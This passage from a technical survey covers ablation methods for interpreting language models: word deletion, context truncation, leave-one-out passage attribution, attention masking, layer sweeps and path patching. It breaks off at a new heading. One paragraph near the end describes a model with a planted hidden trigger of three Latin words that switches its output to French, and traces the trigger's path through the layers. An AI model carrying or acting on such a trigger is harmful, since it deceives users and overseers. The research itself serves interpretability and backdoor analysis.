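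The models read Wikipedia articles, with the ablation applied to a block of 512 tokens. The table gives the share of usable information lost when predicting the first 256 tokens after the block and when predicting the next 256.

| Change to the 512-token block | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
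| Shuffle words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens | 55% | 69% |

Keeping only nouns removed 20% of the information for the first 256 tokens, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. (The paper's abstract gives a loss below 15% for nouns.) For the next 256 tokens, models with only the content words did slightly better than models with the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting. Earlier text from the same article was a poor substitute for the distant context (last row of the table), which is evidence against the idea that distant context only provides the topic.

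These are shares of a small improvement. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered the loss by about 0.04 nats per token, which reduced perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 4%.

O'Connor and Andreas also trained a model on ordinary text and ablated its input only at test time. Deleting word classes considerably worsened its performance, although the same deletions had removed little usable information in the retraining experiment. In Li and Janson's terms, retraining measures the effect of deletion alone, while test-time ablation also measures the effect of giving the model an input it cannot handle. Anyone explaining an existing model has to deal with both effects at once.

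### Deleting kinds of words at test time

In later experiments on larger models, which mostly delete words at test time, function words appear important. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed common words such as "the", "and" and "in" from the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. When GPT-4o removed only the words and punctuation that it classified as safe to delete, accuracy was still lower than the original, at 40.3%. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models store context at these tokens.

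None of their conditions deleted a matching number of other words, so unfamiliar, ungrammatical text could explain much of the drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, though. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" hardly affected question answering, while removing "a" harmed it. A general penalty for broken grammar would not obviously produce that difference.

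When accuracy survives a deletion, the benchmark may be the reason. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed nouns from tests of natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They report the share of above-chance performance that remains,

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{ablated}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

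where $s$ is the score and $c$ is chance. Systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on the benchmark MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. In MNLI, words like "not" in the second sentence often give the answer away.

The models might instead have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prepared 368 new items. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on items without its cues (37% to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs deleted the words that carry the cues, which removed this advantage. All seven models tested on this version kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%).

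Removing words can also bias a model toward one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of MNLI items with intact text and to 87% without nouns. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance without nouns. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score, the figure rose to 49%, so the bias had hidden more than half of the performance the model retained.

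### Changing the length of the context

Truncation leaves the remaining text grammatical. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, start with a single token of context, extend it backwards one token at a time, and track the probabilities for the next word. If $p_c$ is the distribution given the last $c$ tokens and $p_{\max}$ the one given the longest context, they measure

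$$D_c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\max}\,\|\,p_c), \qquad \Delta_c = D_{c-1}-D_c.$$

The score $\Delta_c$ measures how much closer the prediction moves to its final form when the token $c$ places back enters the context. In one example, an owl swoops through a dining-room window, and some sentences later a man explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of" birds. The prediction of "birds" shifts sharply when "owl" enters the context.

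A high score means that the token adds information that the text after it doesn't already provide. If "owl" appeared twice, the nearer mention would be added to the context first and could account for the whole effect. A score is negative when adding the token moves the prediction away from its final form.

The method assumes that a model can handle text that starts mid-sentence, which is reasonable for models whose training data was cut into chunks at arbitrary points, as GPT-2's was. In two sizes of GPT-2 and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, most of the improvement in loss came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were an exception. GPT-J predicted them worst of all words from short contexts, but its predictions of them kept improving and became better than those of common nouns at 162 tokens.

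In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest context that still gives the right next token with a clear lead over the runner-up. They blocked attention to the earlier part of the text instead of deleting it, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

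That figure covers only predictions the model got right with confidence, which are probably the easier ones. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole distribution to match instead of just the top token, predictions needed more context. The experiment tests sufficiency, so even if the last 96 tokens are enough to produce a word, the model may still have used earlier tokens when it had them.

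### The leave-one-out score for a passage

To find out whether one passage mattered, a researcher can delete it and keep the rest. For a question $Q$, a context $C$ made up of passages $s_1, \dots, s_N$, and the response $R$ that the model gave with the full context, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C\setminus\{s_i\}).$$

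The response stays fixed, so the score measures how much less probable the original answer becomes, whatever the model would now write instead.

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked what year a bridge opened and gives the correct year a probability of 0.90. The test measures how passage A in the input affects this probability.

| Where the year is available | Probability without A | Score for A (nats) |
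|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| In A and in passage B | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| In A and in the model's memory | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Only in B | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The score is large only when the model has no other source for the year. In the two middle rows, A contains the answer and the model may well have used it, but the score is almost the same as for an irrelevant passage.

Scoring $N$ passages takes $N+1$ runs of the model. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation in three main ways. They reuse the stored keys and values of the text before the deleted passage, score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, and use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Combinations of these methods run more than 300 times faster, and the small models' scores correlate well with the large model's. However, a smaller model may have learned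 fewer facts, so deleting a passage could change its output but not the large model's.

### When another passage contains the answer

Long documents often state the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched reports, financial filings and similar documents for repetitions of the facts that a benchmark asks about. For 19.5% of the test questions, a required fact also appeared somewhere the benchmark had not marked as its source.

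Yuan and colleagues then covered text with grey boxes in inputs that contained such a copy. 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers survived when they masked the marked source, but only 31% survived when they masked every copy. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers survived the first mask but failed under the second, so a test on the marked source alone would have missed their dependence on the fact. Random masks of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers. The experiment had only 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, selected because their inputs contained copies. Answers survived the first mask because the fact was still in the input, which is different from recovery inside the network after a corrupted prompt.

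Yuan and colleagues handle duplicated facts by masking all copies together. A model writes down the fact in the marked source, searches the document for other places that state it, and checks each one. Masking everything it found closed 78% of the gap between masking only the marked source and masking every known copy. They note that even a perfect version of this method would show only that the answer depends on the fact. If two passages contain the fact, no combination of masks can reveal which one the model read.

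### When the model already knows the answer

Removing every copy of a fact from the input does not stop a model from using it if the model learned it in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the evidence from a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a fact instead of deleting it. In their experiment, a model receives a question and five retrieved passages, and cites passages to support its answer. They pick a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, change it to a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. They classify the claim as coming from the passages if the model repeats the false value, and from memory if it gives the original. When the passages were changed to date the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B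 answered 1967. When asked about a character in *Smokey and the Bandit*, it gave the film's true year, 1977, but cited passages that had been changed to 1952.

By this test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. The share generally rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. Models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for their other claims.

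Abbas and colleagues then tested whether leave-one-out scores could separate the two kinds of claim without a second answer. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random claim from memory scores as more memory-like than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Removing all the passages at once raised this only to 0.619 to 0.751, so repetition between passages cannot be the only problem. Their explanation is that deletion weakens the support for every possible value at once, whereas a false value forces the model to choose between two values.

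The best signals compared the model's predictions with and without the passages only at the disputed token, and averaged 0.79. Even these signals mostly detect what the model knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the false value in the edited text for 191 of them. Used as a warning system, the detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones in every model. Substitution remains the more direct test, but it requires generating a new answer for each claim.

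Substitution also has weaknesses. An early version of the protocol left the true value in the passages' titles, which raised the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%. The result also depends on how implausible the false value is. When the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 4.6% of the model's claims counted as memory, and when it was 120 to 200 years away, 16.3% did. The model may reject a distant date simply because it is implausible. More fundamentally, memory and passage agreed in the original run, and either might have been enough to produce the claim. The edit shows which one prevails when they conflict, and this may differ from what happened when they agreed.

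*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) controls the model's knowledge instead of the passages. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores before and after. Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of fine-tuning. When the models answered without passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

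Scores based on the response's log-probability, including leave-one-out, then shifted lower, and the ranking of the passages changed. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.47 for leave-one-out and 0.34 to 0.56 across all four methods, which included fitted ones such as ContextCite. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest agreement was close to chance. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

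Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. But their labels only show which passages the model had seen in fine-tuning, and a model can still use a familiar passage when it appears in the prompt. The comparison of rankings is therefore stronger evidence than this result about how well the scores identify the passages a model uses.

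They regard the falling scores as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its credit whether or not the model already knows the fact. But leave-one-out estimates the effect of removing the text, and that effect did shrink. A low score is therefore accurate about the text's influence on this model, but it is misleading as a reason to discard the passage as evidence.

They propose judging attribution by how often the model answers correctly before fine-tuning. One test keeps only the highest-ranked passages and measures how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remains. A second removes those passages and measures how much of the gain disappears. With leave-one-out rankings in Qwen3-32B, the top passage alone preserved 56% of the gain, but removing it eliminated only 7%, because the other passages could largely replace it. This approach requires a version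 of the model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers can arrange this for facts taught in fine-tuning, but they rarely have such a version for facts learned in pretraining.

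## Blocking past tokens at a chosen layer

Deleting a passage from the prompt removes it from every layer at once. To find out how deep in the network the passage still matters, researchers leave the prompt intact, let the first layers run normally, and then change what information reaches the current token from earlier positions. Repeating this at each depth gives a layer sweep, a curve of performance against the layer where the change begins.

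In the table, $z_i^k$ is the residual stream of a past token $i$ after layer $k$.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask attention | Sets the score between the current query and key $i$ to $-\infty$ in chosen layers | Does the current token need to read from $i$ at those layers? |
| Zero the cache | Sets the stored key and value of $i$ to zero in chosen layers | The same, with side effects |
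| Noise | Replaces $z_i^k$ with a random vector of equal norm | Does the content of past states matter after layer $k$? |
| Freeze | Uses $z_i^k$ in place of $z_i^l$ at every layer $l > k$ | Do past tokens need more processing after layer $k$? |
| Skip attention | Leaves out the attention output from layer $k$ on | Can the MLPs finish alone? |
| Swap | Replaces $z_i^k$ with a token's state from another prompt | Does the answer follow what $i$ holds after layer $k$? |

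Freezing is the mildest of these interventions. Each later layer applies its own key and value matrices to the frozen states, so the current token can still attend to past tokens, but only using their states from an earlier layer.

### Side effects of blocking a token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call masking "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. With a score of $-\infty$, the blocked token gets zero weight from the softmax, and its weight is shared among the others. If a head gives four tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, masking the first raises the others to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the current token reads more from them. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this increase in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* by zeroing the weight after the softmax. The other weights stay at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, but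 they sum to only 0.5, so the head writes less to the residual stream.

Zeroing the cache differs from masking. A zero key gives a score of 0, and because $e^0 = 1$, the token still receives some of the attention. If the current token scores 2 against its own key and the other 100 tokens are zeroed, those tokens receive $100/(100+e^2)$, or 93%, of the attention but contribute nothing to the output. With masking, the current token would give all its attention to itself.

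In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) zeroed tokens' whole states, one layer at a time, in models they had fine-tuned on small logic puzzles. In GPT-2, accuracy was high when they zeroed every token except the question mark at layer 4. It fell as they left more of the other tokens intact while still zeroing the full stops. Accuracy after zeroing therefore does not simply measure how much information is left.

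The results also varied between models. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. The prompts end with the question, so the question mark is probably the position where the model gives its answer. Zeroing it at a late layer would then destroy the answer, which may explain part of the GPT-2 result.

The first token needs special care because many heads attend to it heavily whatever the prompt contains. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found that blocking it severely harmed performance even when it was only a start-of-text marker, so they always leave it visible.

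Masking a long stretch of text can also impair a model even when the text is irrelevant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added irrelevant filler to a retrieval task. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler while keeping all positions unchanged worsened performance by 1.20 nats and 46 points of accuracy, whereas leaving it visible did no harm. The paper attributes the damage to long gaps between positions, which do not occur in training. The effect varies by model and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Vakilian and colleagues masked text in this way when they looked for the shortest sufficient context, so such damage may have led them to overestimate some of the lengths.

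Blocking other connections as a control helps to distinguish the loss of specific information from general damage to the model. The encoder in *Deneb-Vritra* chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name in 67% of cases. Blocking attention from each option's marker token to its name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the marker's attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect. The researchers had predicted in writing that the model would read the names earlier, in the first third of the network.

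### Masking from layer k upward and up to layer k

Masking past tokens from layer $k$ upward leaves the current token with only the information it received from them in the layers below. If the model still gives the same answer, those lower layers are enough to retrieve the information it needs from the passage. Masking past tokens up to layer $k$ instead tests whether the upper layers are enough.

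A hypothetical 32-layer model has to report a date from a passage. The table shows what happens to the answer if the model can read the passage at layer 10, at layer 25, or at both.

| How the model reads the passage | Mask from layer 15 upward | Mask up to layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Only at layer 10 | Survives | Fails |
| Only at layer 25 | Fails | Survives |
| At both, and either is enough | Survives | Survives |
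| At both, and it needs both | Fails | Fails |

In the third row, a researcher who ran only the upward mask might conclude that the model stops using the passage by layer 15, though layer 25 may still attend to it in the intact model. An upward sweep finds the depth by which the model *can* get enough information from the passage, which may be earlier than the depth where it normally stops attending to it.

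Masking one layer at a time has a similar weakness, since a neighbouring layer may supply the same information. Geva and colleagues therefore masked windows of 9 layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. Their prompts were incomplete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

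The effect also depends on which tokens' attention the researcher blocks. Geva and colleagues blocked only the last token's attention to past tokens, so information could still reach it indirectly through other tokens. Blocking the attention of every later token closes those indirect routes too, but only from the chosen layer on.

### The layer sweep of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) is the reference point for sweeps over past tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used four 32-layer models and four tasks. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B answered 194 questions about capital cities and 1,000 questions from SQuAD (a reading test whose answers are phrases from a given paragraph), and summarised 100 news articles. They used Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, for single-digit addition and subtraction because the other three models did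 this very badly.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz changed the states of all previous tokens at once. For noise, they either shuffled the entries of each state or drew a random vector and rescaled it to the original norm. The table gives the approximate layer from which each model performed as well as it did without the changes.

| Task | Model | Freeze | Noise | Skip attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | 16 | 20–25 | Similar to noise |
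| Arithmetic | Llemma | 16 | 29 | Never |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | 20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | 25 | Never | Never |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 30 | Never | Never |

On the capitals task, the models thus tolerated freezing over the top half of the network and noise over roughly the top 30%. Performance was near chance when the intervention began before a critical layer and much better when it began after that layer. The critical layer ranged from 8 (freezing in Llama 2) to 25 (shuffling in Yi). On arithmetic, Llemma's performance rose gradually with depth.

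On the capitals task, freezing and noise have different effects between about layer 16 and the low twenties. Past tokens need no further processing in those layers, but their content still matters, so the last token must still be reading from them.

For the swap, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the state of "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the state of "France" from the same layer of another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made before a clear transition point, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third of the network. The "Rome" answers alone could mean that the last token was getting the country from another word that had already picked it up. The noise results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because noise replaced every earlier token and the models still tolerated it at a similar depth.

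Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a transformer first gathers information from previous tokens, then processes it internally, with little need for those tokens.

They report exceptions to this claim. On SQuAD, Mistral needed up-to-date states for the paragraph until layer 30 of 32. Yi and Mistral never fully recovered from noise on that task, although both improved sharply after layers 15 to 23. In summarisation, Llama 2 tolerated freezing in about the top 30% of layers, but noise at any depth lowered its scores substantially. Llemma fell to chance on arithmetic whenever they skipped attention, even near the top. They suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model would have to keep using attention throughout.

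### When a model no longer needs its examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, asked at which layer models stop needing those examples. They gave models five pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new sentence to translate. They masked attention to the examples from layer $k$ upward for every later position, including the words of the new sentence.

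In Llama 3.1 8B, translation quality rose from almost nothing to almost its maximum as the mask's starting layer moved a few layers later, and levelled off when the mask began at around layer 13 to 16 of 32. Quality levelled off at layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B and at about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. In these two models, the number of examples had little effect on where quality levelled off.

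When the sentence to be translated was masked, Llama's performance began to rise at a much later layer, climbed slowly, and often levelled off only a few layers before the end. The model mainly uses the examples to identify the task as translation into French, which it can do by halfway through the network, but it needs the words of the source sentence well into the later layers.

GPT-Neo and BLOOM could not translate from an instruction alone. But when the prompt included an instruction that stayed visible at every layer, they stopped needing the examples at an earlier layer than when it had no instruction.

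On code generation, Llama 2 performed poorly and its curve rose only gradually, while StarCoder2 7B, which specialises in code, showed a plateau from layers 20 to 23 of 30. A sharp transition therefore seems to occur only on tasks that the model does well.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier concluded, in *Label Words are Anchors*, that label words collect information from such examples in the early layers. In classification prompts, each example ends with a label such as "Positive". Blocking the label words from attending to the text before them in the first five layers strongly changed the predictions of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking them in the last five layers made almost no difference, and neither did blocking random other words.

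The final token appears to read from the labels much later, in the deeper layers, where its attention to each label predicted the model's answer with an AUROC close to 0.8. This result is a correlation, and attention weights can be misleading, but it suggests that early gathering happens in intermediate tokens as well as in the current one.

### Making tokens wait in mental arithmetic

Mamidanna and colleagues tested arithmetic from both directions. They asked how long every token can go without information from the others, and how soon the last token can then stop reading. Their method for the first question, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the state of token $x_t$ after the first $L$ layers with

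$$\tilde z_t^{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}' \sim P(\mathbf{x}\mid x_t)}\big[z_t^{L}(\mathbf{x}')\big].$$

The average is over prompts of the same form with the same token at position $t$. In "42 + 20 − 15 =", for example, the state of "20" is replaced by its average over prompts in which 20 is the middle number and the other numbers vary. The new state still represents 20 as the second term, but it contains no information about 42.

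Blocking information from earlier tokens in the first 15 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers barely reduced its accuracy on sums of three numbers. Blocking it in the first 16 made accuracy collapse. Mamidanna and colleagues then also restricted the later layers so that only the last token could attend to other tokens, and gradually reduced the number of layers in which it could do so. Two layers were enough (15 and 16, counting from 0). After those layers, the last token attended only to itself and the start marker. With these restrictions, the model solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

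A separate test on the intact network supports these locations. Blocking the last token's attention to the numbers at layer 15 alone caused a large drop on every arithmetic task tested, and blocking it at layer 16 did so on all but two.

This result complicates the exception that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz reported, in which Llemma needed attention at every layer to do arithmetic. Llama 3 could stop attending to other tokens halfway through, but the two experiments used different interventions as well as different models. Skipping attention removes the whole attention output, including what a token reads from itself and from the first token. Noise also destroyed the first token's state, and Llemma tolerated it only in the top 10% of layers. Llemma tolerated freezing, which preserves that state, from the middle of the network. Its failures may therefore come partly from losing the first token,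 which carries no information about the sum. Repeating the noise test with the first token intact would help settle this.

The choice of replacement was crucial to finding such a long wait. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives:

- copying each token's embedding past the waiting layers
- averaging over random tokens instead of well-formed sums
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker
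- running each token through the early layers alone

All four alternatives to the context-aware average reduced accuracy to zero. The early layers apparently do work that every sum requires, such as recognising the format, and only the context-aware average preserves it. A researcher using any of the alternatives would have concluded that tokens must exchange specific information from the start.

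The reduced model worked on prompts of the form "The sum of A and B is", but it solved at most 2% of either the word problems about cookies or the short Python programs that the full model got right. It was also much less faithful in older models. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, the best versions needed 7 or 8 reading layers and solved only 62% and 65%, respectively, of the additions that the full models got right.

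### Late layers that copy a name

In Qwen3-8B, copying a word from the prompt depends on late attention, although copying seems even simpler than arithmetic. He and colleagues used 100 people's names in five short prompts, such as one that introduces "Einstein" as a friend and then asks for the friend's name.

To test sufficiency, they let the last token read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. They ran the real prompt through the window, then moved the last token's state into a second run in which another token replaced the name. Windows in the first half of the 36 layers never produced the name, but those in the second half did, and the widest almost fully succeeded. The most effective windows covered the layers around layer 20 or the final layers, and the effect was weaker near layer 24.

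Blocking the name within 8-layer windows gave consistent results. Windows in the first half of the layers caused few or no failures. The worst failures came from the same two regions in the second half, so the last token normally depends on both.

The sufficiency test stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name. It covered only the easier cases, because He and colleagues first excluded examples in which this blocking alone made the model produce a wrong name or garbled text.

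When those other words could not attend to the name, the model gave a different name for the right person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, it often gave a wrong answer because the last token attended much less to the name. Restoring the last token's original attention weights fixed almost all of these errors. Letting the other words attend to the name at only layers 5 and 6 also helped substantially in those two prompts.

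The other words did not usually store the name. When the last token could read them but not the name, nearly every answer was wrong. But a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes held enough information to recover the name. In this task, early attention mostly prepares the model to attend to the right position, and late attention retrieves the name.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a similar order in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. Each image was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. They copied the last token's state from one run into another that used a different image and question.

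Copying the last token's state from the other run changed almost nothing up to layer 20 of 36. At layers 23 to 29, the model answered with the letter that its own image showed in the panel that had held the answer in the other run. From layer 30, it gave the other run's letter. The model first stores the panel's location in the last token's state, then retrieves the letter from that location several layers later.

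### Replacing the prompt's cache during generation

Most of these tasks have answers of only a few tokens. In a longer answer, the model can also attend to the tokens it has already generated. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) therefore jointly varied the layer $L$ from which they replaced the prompt's stored keys and values and the number $W$ of tokens generated before the replacement. One replacement set all these keys and values to zero. Another took them from a prompt of equal length with the same chat formatting but meaningless filler in place of the user's text.

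Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, on a sample of GSM8K school maths problems. It solved 90% with its cache intact. They then replaced the cache from a chosen layer upward at the start of the answer, using either the filler or zeros. When they replaced it from layer 33, the model matched its intact accuracy with both replacements. From layer 30, it solved 88% with the filler and 48% with zeros. From layer 27, it solved 1% with zeros.

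The prompt mattered less once the model had generated part of the answer. With replacement from layer 27, accuracy reached 87% when the filler was introduced after 25 generated tokens, but with zeros this took about 170. The paper gives a median length of 147 tokens for this task. If that refers to the answers, as seems likely, the model had finished more than half of them before the zeros were introduced, and the apparent recovery is partly because those answers had nothing left to disrupt. The earlier recovery with the filler may have happened because the model had gathered what it needed into the states of the new tokens, or because its first sentence had restated the numbers in the problem.

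The same difference between filler and zeros appeared in all four models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that upper layers depend on the prompt's form but not its content. Their filler preserved the first token, the role markers and the length, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these matters. Zeroed keys also still receive attention, as in the example with 100 tokens, so some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves.

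At lower layers, inserting the cache of a different programming problem did more damage than inserting filler, and the cache of a problem from an unrelated family did the most. This extra damage is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

### How well the two-phase claim holds

The claim that models gather first and process later means both that past tokens need little processing after the middle of the network and that the current token stops reading from them. Freezing tests only the first part, because the current token can still read from frozen tokens.

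The first statement has good support. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, but only for tokens up to a chosen position, and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. The same layers were important for predicting the next token at the position where they ran. Most of these results come from 10 maths problems, but they point to a similar conclusion to freezing, using a different method.

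Engineers use the same property to process prompts faster. *SwiftKV* (2024) computes the keys and values of all later layers from the output of one earlier layer, which in effect freezes the prompt at that layer. *RidgeFill* (2026), which surveys such methods and proposes another, reports that SwiftKV reduces the computation for reading a prompt by 25% to 50% with little loss of accuracy, but that quality falls quickly with larger reductions. Because SwiftKV retrains the projections of the skipped layers, using about 680 million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, its success shows what a model can adapt to and is weaker evidence about the original network.

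Whether the second statement holds depends on the task. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) clearly supports it in one case. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a hidden trigger during training, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. Attention heads gather the trigger into the last position at layers 3 to 7 of 32. The signal then stays at that position through the middle of the network, and the MLP of the final layer turns it into French words. Even here, the attention output of layer 17 contributed about 22% of the effect, for reasons Kulumba and colleagues could not determine.

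Arithmetic in Llama 3 also fits this pattern, although the model gathers information from earlier tokens in a brief burst in the middle layers. Name copying and image reading do not fit, because the model is still moving the answer from its source to the last token well into the second half of the layers, and in name copying almost until the final layer.

The type of information probably explains much of this variation. A model can determine early which language to write in or which task to perform, but it often reads a particular word or letter only shortly before producing it. Most of the comparisons are between different models, whose differences could also contribute. The translation experiments avoid that problem because they compare two kinds of information within the same Llama model. The examples became unnecessary about halfway through the layers, while the source sentence remained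 important almost to the last layer.

Processing also begins before gathering ends. In Geva and colleagues' factual prompts, early MLPs add facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and the final token reads the result later. In arithmetic, the waiting tokens perform necessary computation. Both cases reverse the order in the two-phase description, since tokens first process information separately and the last token then collects the results.

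## Removing attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them

A layer sweep finds the depth at which a model still needs its past tokens, but not which parts of those layers use them. To find the parts, researchers ablate components one at a time. For a single attention head, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the output measure, such as the logit difference.
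2. Run it again, replacing the head's output with zero, a mean or another chosen value, either at every position or only at positions of interest.
3. Let all later layers respond, and record the output again.
4. Average the change over the prompts, restore the head, and move on to the next one.

The procedure for an MLP is the same, with the MLP's whole output as the target. In both cases the result is a total effect.

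Michel and colleagues (2019) removed the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little, as Kadem and Zheng recount. But even when removing each part alone has little effect, removing them all together can have a large one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed MLPs from GPT-2 small during indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The model still did well when they removed any one MLP except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP after the first.

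### Removing one connection

Ablating a head changes the input to every later component. Edge ablation can test whether head $h$ matters because of what it passes to one later component $r$. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, researchers can change the input of $r$ from $x_r$ to $x_r - a_h + \tilde a_h$, where $a_h$ is the head's output and $\tilde a_h$ its replacement, while all other components still receive the original $a_h$. If $r$ is an attention head, they can change only its query, key or value.

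One can also isolate a whole chain of connections from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain this with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, the network computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 ,$$

where $x_0$ to $x_3$ are four copies of the same input, one for each path. To test whether $f_1$ relies on the output of $f_0$, a researcher replaces $x_3$ with a different input and leaves the other three copies alone. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so in a large model nobody can test them all.

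Wang and colleagues introduced a more practical version of path patching, which measures how a sender head $h$ affects a receiver $r$:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with $h$ at its altered value and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that $r$ would receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the input to $r$ to the recorded value, and let everything after $r$ respond.

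The MLPs recompute their outputs in the second step, so the measured path from $h$ to $r$ includes any MLPs in between. This "direct" effect is broader than the one defined earlier, in which everything except the ablated component stays fixed.

### Induction heads

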